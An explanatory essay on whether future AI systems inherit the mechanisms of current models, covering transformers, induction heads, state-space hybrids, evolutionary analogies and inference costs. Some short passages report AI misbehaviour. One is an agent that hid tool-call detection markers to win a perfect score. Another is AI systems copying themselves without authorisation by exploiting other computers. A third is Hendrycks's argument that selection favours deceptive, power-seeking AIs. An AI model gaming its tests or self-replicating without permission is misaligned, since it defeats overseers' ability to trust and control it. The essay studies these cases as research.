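# Efficiency pressure and whether future AI systems will inherit the mechanisms of current models

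## What would it mean for a future AI system to inherit a current model's mechanisms?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Engineers design the structure of that computation, called the architecture, and training then sets the billions of numbers in it, called the weights. A trained model also has mechanisms, which are internal procedures such as copying a name from an earlier sentence. Nobody programmed these procedures, so researchers have to discover them by examining the network's internal computations.

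Nearly all the leading models of 2026 are transformers, a design from 2017, or close relatives of it. Transformers need a lot of compute to process long texts, and developers compete on cost as well as capability. Will that competition push them to a fundamentally different architecture? And will they train new systems from scratch or build them from existing models? These questions are separate because developers can reuse old weights in a new architecture or train an old architecture from random weights. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) opens with a problem that both questions bear on, which is whether findings about the mechanisms of one model transfer to others. The answer affects how much of what researchers now understand will be useful later.

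### How a transformer computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which was designed for machine translation. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 37,000 entries in the paper's English–German system). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the base model, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part adds its result to its input vectors.

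Attention moves information between tokens. From every token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying the vector with learned matrices. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how well the two match, and the scores decide how much of each value the first token receives:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, stacked into matrices, and d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output is the average of their values in those proportions. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large as d grows. When the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance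 d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would leave the softmax with gradients too small to learn from.

A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The 2017 base model had eight heads per layer. In a language model, a mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

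The feed-forward part works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets the negative results to zero, and multiplies by another: max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. After the last layer, a final matrix and a softmax produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

To write text, the software picks a token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Because of the mask, the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when a new one is added, so the software stores them in what is called the KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, as Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, while the number of query–key comparisons needed to read a prompt grows with the square of its length. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons,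 and one of 100,000 tokens needs about five billion.

### Where the weights come from

Training from scratch begins with random weights. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a vast body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training starts from the base model's weights and turns the model into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, and they use reinforcement learning in environments such as programming tasks, where a test scores each attempt.

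As a rule of thumb, training a model takes C ≈ 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of six. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

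Many current models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and for these models N counts only the active parameters. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which Tan and colleagues list 104 billion as active. Training it therefore takes about 6.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, rather than the 1.7 × 10¹³ it would take if all the parameters were active. The rule leaves out the query–key comparisons, so it underestimates the computation needed for very long texts. It still shows why a developer might prefer to start from existing weights, since computation is proportional to D and a model that already works may need few further tokens.

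### An example of a mechanism: the induction head

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analysed small transformers and found pairs of attention heads that continue repeated patterns. Suppose a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the text now reaches "Mrs" again. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" has copied into each token's vector information about the token before it, so the vector for "Dursley" contains information about "Mrs". In a later layer, the second head, called an induction head, matches the query of the current "Mrs" against keys that contain this information. The best match is "Dursley", so the head copies it forward and raises its probability as the next token.

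The pair of heads completes sequences of the form [A][B] … [A] with [B]. It does so even for random tokens, so the model is running a small algorithm and has not simply memorised common word pairs. A single-layer transformer cannot do this, because the key for "Dursley" has to contain information about the preceding token before the matching starts.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and saw induction heads form abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which is known as in-context learning. Before it, their prediction error was less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. From then on, it was about 0.4 nats lower. The models also became worse at predicting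 the first "Mrs Potter" after two instances of "Mrs Dursley", which is the mistake this mechanism would produce.

It is less certain how much of in-context learning comes from induction heads. When Olsson and colleagues switched the heads off in small models, in-context learning fell sharply, but they had only correlational evidence for large models. Later work tested causation in larger models, though on artificial token sequences. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and severely weakened one with 3 billion, whereas removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from "function vector" heads, which carry a compressed representation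 of the task, so induction accounts for at most part of in-context learning. Induction is well established as a copying mechanism, and few mechanisms in language models have been studied as much.

### What a successor can share with a predecessor

People who say that one model is "based on" another may mean that it has the same architecture, that its training started from the other model's weights, that its developers reused the old data and training environments, or that it ended up with the same mechanisms. The induction head shows how a successor can share some of these with its predecessor without sharing the others.

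A transformer's architecture does not specify induction heads, but it affects how easily they form. Olsson and colleagues changed their models so that each key was a blend of the current token's key and the previous token's, which builds in the function of a previous-token head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning for the first time, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) builds a copying component into the design, and the resulting models can still copy with much less of the learned mechanism for it. On repeated random sequences of 128 tokens, they copied better than ordinary models, although the rest of the network contained only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

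Training data matter because induction helps only where text repeats itself. Almost all text does, and when Olsson and colleagues trained some of their small models on a different dataset, the induction heads formed in the same way. The mechanism itself is in the weights, so copying the weights also copies the induction heads, which persist unless further training or replacing parts of the model destroys them.

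Architecture and weights give a table with four cells, each of which has a real model in it.

| | Copied weights | Fresh weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Same architecture** | DeepSeek-R1, from the base model of DeepSeek-V3 | A second Pythia-160M, from another random seed |
| **New architecture** | Phi-Mamba, from a pretrained transformer | Mamba-130M |

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made its reasoning model R1 in 2025 by further training an existing base model, mainly with reinforcement learning. As an experimental control, Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a small open transformer, with a second Pythia of the same design, trained from different random starting weights and with the training text in a different order.

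Mamba is a state-space model with no attention. It compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, and a "short convolution" in each layer mixes every token with the few just before it. The original paper, *Mamba* (2023), reports that a two-layer version solved an induction task perfectly after training on sequences of 256 tokens. Phi-Mamba has similar layers but was made from a pretrained transformer. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes how its makers replaced the transformer's attention with state-space layers, kept most of the other parameters and retrained the result on only 3 billion tokens.

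A new architecture is thus not evidence that a model was trained from scratch, or vice versa. Jamba and Jet-Nemotron are both hybrid models, which keep full attention in some layers and use cheaper layers elsewhere, but Tan and colleagues classify Jamba as trained from scratch and Jet-Nemotron as converted from a pretrained model. Competition over cost first affects which row of the table a model falls in, while its column depends on whether developers reuse what they have.

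The boundaries between the cells are blurry, because a developer can copy only some of the weights and an architecture can be more or less new. *Copy-Paste Language Models* adds one component to a transformer, whereas Mamba uses no attention.

### Inheritance and convergence

Organisms can resemble each other because they inherited a trait from a common ancestor or because they evolved it separately, and biologists have long had to tell these cases apart. A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper contain the same bones in the same order because all three animals descend from an ancestor that had them. Human and octopus eyes both have a lens that projects an image onto a retina, but the two lineages evolved them separately. Their structure shows this, since the nerve fibres in the human eye run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit, while those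 in the octopus eye run behind.

An AI model inherits a mechanism when it receives it through weights copied from an earlier model. If separately trained models learn the same mechanism, that is convergence. Copied weights can carry over accidents and faults as well as useful mechanisms, just as whales inherited the finger bones in their flippers. Convergence gives us reason to expect only mechanisms that the task rewards and the architecture makes easy to learn.

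*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) provides a clear case of inheritance under a new architecture. The method keeps the 2% of a transformer's attention heads that do most to retrieve information from the context and replaces the rest with state-space layers. The resulting hybrid closed the performance gap with the original. Cruder schemes needed 10 to 13 times as many heads, and their performance depended on whether they happened to include the layers containing the original's important retrieval heads. One can therefore trace each of the hybrid's retrieval heads to a specific head in the original transformer.

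Wang and colleagues looked for convergence between two architectures by comparing Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into features that tend to respond to one recognisable thing each. For every feature in Pythia, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely over a million tokens of text. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds and 0.81 between two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. On this measure, changing the architecture reduced the correlation only slightly more than changing the random seed did. The high scores came mostly from simple features, such as those that respond to a single word, and sparse autoencoders capture only some of what goes on in a network, so the results are weaker evidence about complex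 features.

Mamba also performs induction. Wang and colleagues replaced internal values with those from an altered text, observed how the prediction changed, and traced the procedure mainly to the 17th of Mamba's 24 layers. There the short convolution merges A and B and writes them into the model's memory, from which a later A retrieves B. The convolution plays the same role as the transformer's previous-token head. Unlike in the transformer, however, the information enters the memory one position late, at the token after B, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why. This delay marks a separate origin, as the course of the nerve fibres does in the eye.

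Different designs do not always converge on the same mechanism, however. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of seven designs to read a list of paired symbols and give the partner of one symbol. The transformer succeeded completely. Based, a model that combines linear attention (another way of compressing the past into a fixed-size memory) with short convolutions, came close, and both used the two-step procedure of an induction head. Mamba gave the right answer a probability of about 90% at best and did the task within one layer. It failed to learn the task without its short convolution. Two older relatives, H3 and Hyena, failed even with all their parts.

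When the task was changed so that paired items need not be neighbours, Mamba no longer needed the convolution and instead used a two-layer procedure like the transformer's. So separately trained models tend to develop induction, but only if their architecture has a workable way to pass information from one token to the next. When that architecture includes attention, models seem to learn to use it. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B, a hybrid made mostly of Mamba layers, cut its score on a broad multiple-choice exam from 64.3% to 34.9%, where guessing would give 25%.

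Inheritance and convergence are also harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Pythia and Mamba share no weights, but they were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, which may explain some of their similarity. Octopuses and humans likewise evolved their eyes separately, but both build them with the help of a gene, Pax6, that their common ancestor already had. Models today also learn from text that other models wrote, and a developer can train one model to reproduce the outputs of another, which may pass on traits without copying any weights.

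## Does natural selection apply to the development of AI?

Developers copy designs that work and abandon designs that don't, so the population of AI models changes in a way that resembles biological evolution. If the resemblance is close enough, evolutionary theory might show whether architectures will change gradually or in jumps, and how much new models will keep from earlier ones. Much of the current debate responds to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Hendrycks's critics mostly accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but disagree with him about how much follows from that.

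### Lewontin's conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to a few conditions that make no mention of genes. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, words them as follows:

- Variation: individuals differ in their characteristics.
- Retention: later versions of individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: different variants propagate at different rates.

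He expects AI systems to vary because many developers will build them for different purposes, from military defence to personal assistance. He uses "fitness" to mean how widely a system propagates. People adopt systems that are more accurate, efficient or adaptable, suppliers keep improving products that sell, and competitors copy those products.

Retention is the condition most relevant to what future models inherit from current ones, and Hendrycks defines it broadly. Developers meet it if they copy earlier AIs, learn from them or let them influence the next generation in any way. For example, developers can adjust the parameters of an earlier version, or one AI can imitate another. Hendrycks holds that retention occurs even when developers train models from scratch, because they reuse effective architectures, datasets and training environments, which shape a new model much as surroundings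 shape a person. Retention is also compatible with rapid progress, since each version only has to resemble the one just before it.

By this standard, DeepSeek-R1, which started from copied weights, and Mamba-130M, which started from random ones, both count as retention, so the condition does not distinguish inheritance from convergence. Hendrycks keeps the condition general deliberately because he wants conclusions that hold whether future AI is an improved chatbot or belongs to a new paradigm. He compares this to predicting eclipses before anyone fully understood gravity. But because the argument applies to every architecture, it cannot be used to predict which one will spread.

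As Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?*, Lewontin's own 1970 version is stricter, because it requires a correlation between parents and offspring in how much they contribute to future generations. The successors of a successful model must therefore share what made it successful more than the successors of other models do. A general resemblance between one generation and the next isn't enough. If all developers draw on the same published architectures and the same web text, a new model may resemble a rival's last model as much as its own developer's.

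### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, gives the change in the average of a trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is its number of successors, and w̄ is the average number of successors. Δz is the average trait value of an individual's successors minus the individual's own value. E is the average over the earlier generation. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with high values of z leave more successors. Cov(w, z)/w̄ is the selection term, and E(wΔz)/w̄ is the transmission term, which measures how successors differ from their predecessors.

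In an invented population of 100 model designs, 20 are hybrids. The variable z is 1 for a hybrid and 0 for any other design, so its average, z̄, is 0.20. Hybrids average 1.5 successors each and the other designs 1.0, which makes 30 + 80 = 110 successors, or an average (w̄) of 1.1 per design. If every successor keeps its predecessor's design, 30 of the 110 are hybrids, and their share rises by 7.3 percentage points, from 20% to 27.3%. The equation gives the same result: the average of w × z is 0.30, the covariance is 0.30 − 1.1 × 0.20 = 0.08, and 0.08/1.1 is 0.073.

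If a tenth of the hybrids' successors revert to full attention in every layer, only 27 of the 110 successors are hybrids, and the hybrids' share rises by 4.5 points. The selection term is the same as before, but the transmission term is now 0.2 × 1.5 × (−0.1)/1.1, or −2.7 points. The table adds two cases, with all figures in rounded percentage points.

| What happens to the successors | Selection term | Transmission term | Change in hybrid share |
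|---|---|---|---|
| All keep their predecessor's design | +7.3 | 0 | +7.3 |
| A tenth of the hybrids' successors revert | +7.3 | −2.7 | +4.5 |
| Each has a 20% chance of being a hybrid, whatever its predecessor was | +7.3 | −7.3 | 0 |
| A tenth of the other designs' successors become hybrids | +7.3 | +7.3 | +14.5 |

In the Price equation, inheritance enters through the transmission term. When a successor's design does not depend on its predecessor's, this term exactly cancels the effect of selection, even though each generation as a whole looks just like the last. Hendrycks cites the equation to show that evolution requires only similarity between versions, not copying. That is correct, but how much of selection's effect lasts depends on how similar successors are to their predecessors.

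The trait could also be something in the weights, such as a fault that training would not produce again. If developers train every successor from scratch, the fault disappears in one generation, even if the models that carry it have many successors. If they start from copied weights, most successors keep it. An induction head would persist either way, because training on ordinary text tends to produce it again. So whether AI development retains a trait depends on the trait and on how developers make the next model.

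For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance equals the share of individuals with it, times the share without it, times the difference between the two groups' average numbers of successors. If only one design in 100 were a hybrid, the same advantage would raise the hybrids' share by half a percentage point. Selection is slow when nearly all the population is alike, as the leading models now are in architecture.

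The equation is an identity that holds for any population in which one can count successors and assign each to a predecessor. It cannot produce a forecast without numbers for that population, and for AI those numbers depend largely on what developers decide to build.

### How Darwinian is the process?

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that too many processes meet them for Hendrycks to infer much from this. They compare these processes using the "Darwinian spaces" of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places populations along several dimensions according to how closely they fit the standard case of evolution. The dimensions include how faithfully individuals replicate, how much their success depends on their own features rather than on luck, and how smooth the "fitness landscape" is.

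A fitness landscape is a map of possible designs in which height represents success. On a smooth landscape, small changes in design make small differences to success, so a population can improve gradually. A rugged landscape has sharp peaks and troughs. Standard Darwinian populations have plenty of variation, replicate with high but imperfect fidelity, and have fairly smooth fitness landscapes. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they multiply at different rates but have no source of variation.

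AI development differs from biological evolution in several ways. In organisms, new variants come mainly from mutation and recombination. Hendrycks doesn't settle what would produce variants in AI. Boudry and Friederich point out that the changes might be accidental copying errors or deliberate, and small or large, but they expect designers to matter most. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, so they can make large changes or replace a whole design, while organisms mostly change in small steps. The same would apply to AI systems that designed their own successors.

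AI development also differs from most animal evolution in that lineages borrow from each other. Most animals inherit nearly everything from their parents, although bacteria often exchange genes with unrelated neighbours. Companies combine features of their own earlier products with features of their competitors' products, and open-source releases make this easier. Boudry and Friederich argue that as more developers borrow, lines of descent mix and natural selection explains less.

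The Price equation makes this objection precise. In the last case in the table, eight successors of ordinary designs became hybrids. If they count as altered successors of the ordinary designs, the transmission term accounts for 7.3 of the 14.5 points. If they count as extra successors of the hybrids that the developers copied, the selection term accounts for all 14.5. The part that selection explains therefore depends on which model one calls the parent.

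One of Hendrycks's own examples fits the objection better than it fits his argument. He describes how web browsers evolved as users abandoned Internet Explorer for better rivals such as Chrome. Microsoft then moved to a new browser, Edge, built on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Users selected between browsers, but Microsoft replaced its browser technology wholesale with technology from another lineage.

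Hendrycks and his critics disagree most sharply about whether AI will become selfish. Hendrycks argues that competition will favour systems that deceive people and seek power. Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals, whose breeders choose which ones reproduce and have often favoured docility. They add that domesticated animals can still be dangerous, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

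Boudry and Friederich partly concede a weakness in their argument about foresight. Aircraft designers can rely on aerodynamics, but nobody understands neural networks nearly as well. They suggest that AI engineers may be returning to an older kind of engineering, in which breeders worked by trial and error without knowing how inheritance worked. Designers can still try a radically new architecture without that kind of knowledge, but they have less reason to expect it to succeed.

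### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *Evolvable AI*, in which the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that AI systems whose components and learning rules undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, is an example of an ecosystem, though a confined one.

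*Evolvable AI* describes some current techniques as gradually approaching the ecosystem scenario, above all the Darwin Gödel Machine. This program repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version and tests the result. Boudry replied in a letter to PNAS that condensed a longer essay. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he classifies the program as breeding, because people chose the coding benchmarks that decide which agents have descendants. The agents also pass on program code, so the system is not evidence of whether a new network will inherit an old one's weights.

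The two sides also disagree about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that the development of these models resembles ecology more than husbandry, because the models are easy to copy and many users and competitors shape which ones succeed. Boudry answers that crops and dogs also had thousands of breeders with no central plan. He thinks that having breeders with different aims makes it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction.

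In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry respond that breeding can go wrong too, because people will inevitably judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or did so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this copying is not yet a result of evolution but argue that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that developers may be able to test only behaviour, but notes that animal breeders did the same for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

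Two models that give the same answers through different internal mechanisms get the same score on a behavioural test. Selection by benchmark therefore preserves a mechanism only if the mechanism affects the score or developers copy the weights that contain it.

The two scenarios make different kinds of inheritance likely, though neither guarantees them. A system that copies itself to another computer copies its weights, and with them all its mechanisms. It would need enormous resources to pretrain a successor, and even converting its architecture would require further training. Such systems would therefore probably inherit both weights and architecture, at least at first. Breeders can reuse the weights, the architecture, both or neither.

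Boudry also quotes Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology and AI, who observes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than on whole systems that struggle to survive. On this view, an architecture can spread through many companies that each discard their old weights, and a set of weights can have many descendants even as its architecture goes out of use. A family tree of models would therefore show only one of several lines of descent.

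Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. It is also hard to settle how close current systems are to an ecosystem, because neither side has stated a measurement that would decide it.

### How quickly would a population adapt?

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, put numbers on the difference that learning and design can make. In their mathematical model, each individual chooses between two actions, a and b. It chooses a with probability f, and in each generation a is the successful action with probability p. Only individuals that chose the successful action reproduce, and each has m offspring. A lineage's expected logarithmic growth per generation is

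log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

which is greatest when f = p. A lineage that always chose the likelier action would die out the first time the other one succeeded. Lo and Zhao call the growth that a population loses by deviating from the best behaviour its "growth regret":

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

The environment then changes permanently, so that a different value of f becomes best. A small "adapted" lineage already behaves in the new way, while the rest of the population still behaves in the old way. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to adjust:

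- Darwinian: behaviour is fixed, and the adapted lineage grows until it dominates.
- Lamarckian: the other lineage also learns and passes on what it has learned, closing a fixed fraction of the remaining gap in each generation.
- Agent-directed: before learning, the other lineage generates variants of itself, and an external evaluator picks the one closest to the new optimum.

In their numerical example, p changes from 0.40 to 0.60 and one individual in 10,000 starts out adapted. Learning closes 10% of the gap per generation, and the agent tries a single variant, which can close up to half the gap. Cutting growth regret to 1% of its initial value takes about 145 generations by Darwinian selection, 22 by Lamarckian learning and 6.2 by agent-directed search. With ten variants instead of one, the search takes 3.9 generations. Each additional variant helps less because no variant can close more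 than half the gap.

Darwinian selection is slow here mainly because the adapted lineage starts out rare. Lo and Zhao call this delay the "seed penalty" and show that it grows with log(1/q), where q is the lineage's initial share. In the example, dividing log(1/q) by the lineage's growth advantage of 0.081 per generation gives about 114 of the 145 generations. If no individual starts out adapted, Darwinian selection never succeeds, because the model has no mutation. The other two mechanisms have no such penalty, because the majority can change its own behaviour without being replaced by a minority.

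AI development is closer to the faster mechanisms of adaptation than to natural selection. Developers who see a rival's cheaper architecture succeed can adopt it for their next model, so it can spread without any of them going out of business. Further training of an existing model is fairly literally Lamarckian, since the successor inherits weights that its predecessor acquired by learning. AI systems that run their own research correspond to agent-directed adaptation.

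However, the size of the gaps depends on invented parameters, and the ranking holds only if learning is effective enough. In the example, Lamarckian adaptation would be slower in the long run than Darwinian selection if learning closed less than about 7.8% of the gap per generation. The example also assumes that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator always identifies the best one, neither of which is guaranteed in research on new architectures.

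When Lo and Zhao gave the evaluator a wrong target, the agent moved towards it as fast as it would have moved towards the right one, and extra variants only made it get there sooner. They cite a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that testers used to detect invented tool calls. In the model, the population could still recover, because a lineage with the right behaviour survived and eventually outgrew the other. But recovery could take very long if the wrong target was close to the right one.

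The same could happen with architectures. If developers judged designs mainly on short texts, they might reject one that processes long texts more efficiently, and searching faster would not correct the mistake. It would help if someone had kept working on the rejected design. Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, reports a related benefit of keeping inferior variants as a hedge against unpredictable change, though he tested it only on simple synthetic regression problems.

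### Crossing a valley of worse designs

Lo and Zhao's model has a single peak, so every step towards the optimum is an improvement. Neural network architectures may have several peaks. A better design might require several changes that work only in combination, in which case the intermediate designs would be worse than the current one.

Blind selection rarely reaches a better design when the intermediate steps are worse than the starting point. Suppose a better architecture needs two changes, and either change alone halves a model's number of successors. Sixteen models with one of the changes would leave eight in the next generation, then four, two and one. The half-changed design would usually disappear before the second change arose. A designer who expected the two changes to work together could make both in a single prototype, so no half-changed model would have to attract customers.

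Mamba depended on its short convolution in Arora and colleagues' recall experiments, which suggests that such combinations exist. A developer who had tested the design's other components on that task without it would have rejected them. Biology differs only in degree, though, since Boudry and Friederich note that organisms occasionally make large genetic jumps too, such as the duplication of a whole chromosome.

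Designers can work through inferior designs to reach a better one only if they suspect that the better one exists and somebody pays for the models that fail along the way. Competition both encourages and discourages this, because it rewards a company that finds a much cheaper design but penalizes one that spends a training run on an inferior design.

Developers may also avoid the valley of poorly performing designs by using hybrid models, which let them replace the transformer a few layers at a time if the intermediate designs perform well enough. Such a gradual change would not show that blind selection was at work, because a designer with foresight would also take an easy path if one existed. A successful leap past designs that performed badly would be better evidence of foresight.

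Even without foresight, pressure for efficiency can produce new architectures. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, argue that it did so in animal nervous systems. By "computational architecture" they mean the basic operations, representations, memory and flow of control with which a nervous system works. They distinguish five types:

- Decentralised: a diffuse nerve net with no brain, as in the hydra.
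- Centralised: a brain that turns sensory input into commands in a mostly one-way flow, as in flatworms.
- Recurrent: a brain that feeds its output back into earlier stages, as in insects.
- Laminated: a brain with several recurrent systems that work in parallel and interact, as in birds and mammals.
- Reflective: a brain that can represent and modify its own flow of control, as in humans.

Barron and colleagues propose that the new architecture in each of these transitions first performed an existing function more efficiently. They do not attribute the transitions to abilities that animals gained later, because natural selection cannot favor a change for its future benefits. Brains use a lot of energy; the human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its daily energy. A recurrent network can reuse the same neurons over several cycles, where a one-way network would need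 additional layers. This saves space but takes more time, a tradeoff that is worthwhile when running the loop takes less energy than maintaining the extra neurons. The animal may have gained no new ability at first, but signals that persisted in the loops later made new kinds of working memory possible.

This account supports the idea that competition over cost could change the architecture of AI and not just refine it. It also suggests that a design chosen to save money might later make new abilities possible. It is weaker evidence that this will happen, because brains don't fossilise and Barron and colleagues offer their account as an explanation of how the transitions could have occurred. They also stress that efficient designs have drawbacks, since recurrent networks are harder to train, and that many animals do well with simpler nervous systems. The architecture that efficiency pressure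 favours therefore depends on which resource is scarce and what the system has to do.

Barron and colleagues expect such transitions to be hard to reverse, because once a lineage has evolved functions that depend on the new architecture, the old one can't easily reproduce them. Engineers have more freedom because they can return to a published design decades later. Mamba, for example, brings back the fixed-size memory of the recurrent networks that transformers displaced. But engineers face a similar obstacle when users have come to depend on what the current architecture does well. A successor that compresses earlier text may be cheaper to run, but it still has to find exact details in long documents, and models without full attention have tended to struggle with that.

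## Which costs push developers away from the standard transformer?

Developers pay for a language model's computation at three stages. They train each version once. Then, for every request, the model reads the prompt (prefill) and writes its answer one token at a time (decoding). Each stage strains a different part of the hardware, so an architecture that saves a lot at one stage may save little at another.

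### What limits each stage

During training and prefill, a chip can load a weight from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens, so the speed of its arithmetic is usually the limit. Decoding can't work this way because each new token depends on the one before, as Ma and Patterson explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations and read 10¹³ bytes per second. It has to perform 100 operations for each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. When it decodes for a single user, it performs about two operations per weight, and a weight often takes up two bytes. That is about one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle about 99% of the time. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory, therefore limits decoding speed.

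Memory capacity matters too, since memory has to hold the weights and the KV caches of all current requests. Power constrains every stage. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips need more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes. Once a data centre draws all the power it can get, its owner can serve more users only by getting more work out of each watt.

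### The quadratic cost of reading

Each token attends to itself and every earlier token, so a prompt of n tokens needs 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 comparisons in each attention head. *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Qwen3.5-2B, a small hybrid model. When the prompt grows from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the work grows 64-fold for full attention and 8-fold for linear attention.

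One comparison takes little computation, however, so the quadratic term matters only in long texts. An illustrative transformer might have 30 billion parameters and 60 layers, each with 64 query heads of dimension 128. Applying its weights to one token takes about 60 billion operations. Comparing that token with one earlier token, and adding in the earlier token's value, takes about 2 million operations over all heads and layers (4 × 64 × 128 × 60). On average, a token is compared with half the prompt, so attention takes as many operations as applying the weights when the prompt reaches about 61,000 tokens.

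The same ratio holds in training. If developers pretrain this model on texts of 8,000 tokens, attention adds only about 13% to the arithmetic, so they have little reason to abandon full attention when pretraining on short texts.

### The linear growth of the KV cache

In the illustrative model, the 64 query heads share eight sets of keys and values, a common economy called grouped-query attention. Each token adds one key and one value per set and layer:

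2 × 60 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 245,760 bytes

In a 60-layer model with full attention in every layer, the cache for a text of a million tokens takes about 246 GB. If only a quarter of the layers use full attention, the cache shrinks to about 61 GB, plus a small fixed amount of memory for the other 45 layers. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs without Retraining* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2026) reports that Ornith-1.0-397B has this proportion, with full attention in 15 of its 60 layers. In Qwen3.5-2B, each linear-attention layer uses 1 MiB regardless of the text's length.

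| Length of text | Attention arithmetic in prefill, relative to weight arithmetic | KV cache, full attention in 60 layers | KV cache, full attention in 15 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.16 | 2.5 GB | 0.6 GB |
| 100,000 tokens | 1.6 | 25 GB | 6 GB |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 16 | 246 GB | 61 GB |

The chip has to read the whole cache for every token it generates. AI chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and by Ma and Patterson's figures, eight stacks of the newest type deliver about 16.4 terabytes per second. At that rate, reading 246 GB takes 15 milliseconds, so the model could generate at most about 67 tokens per second for this text, even without counting the time to read its weights. Reading 61 GB takes less than 4 milliseconds.

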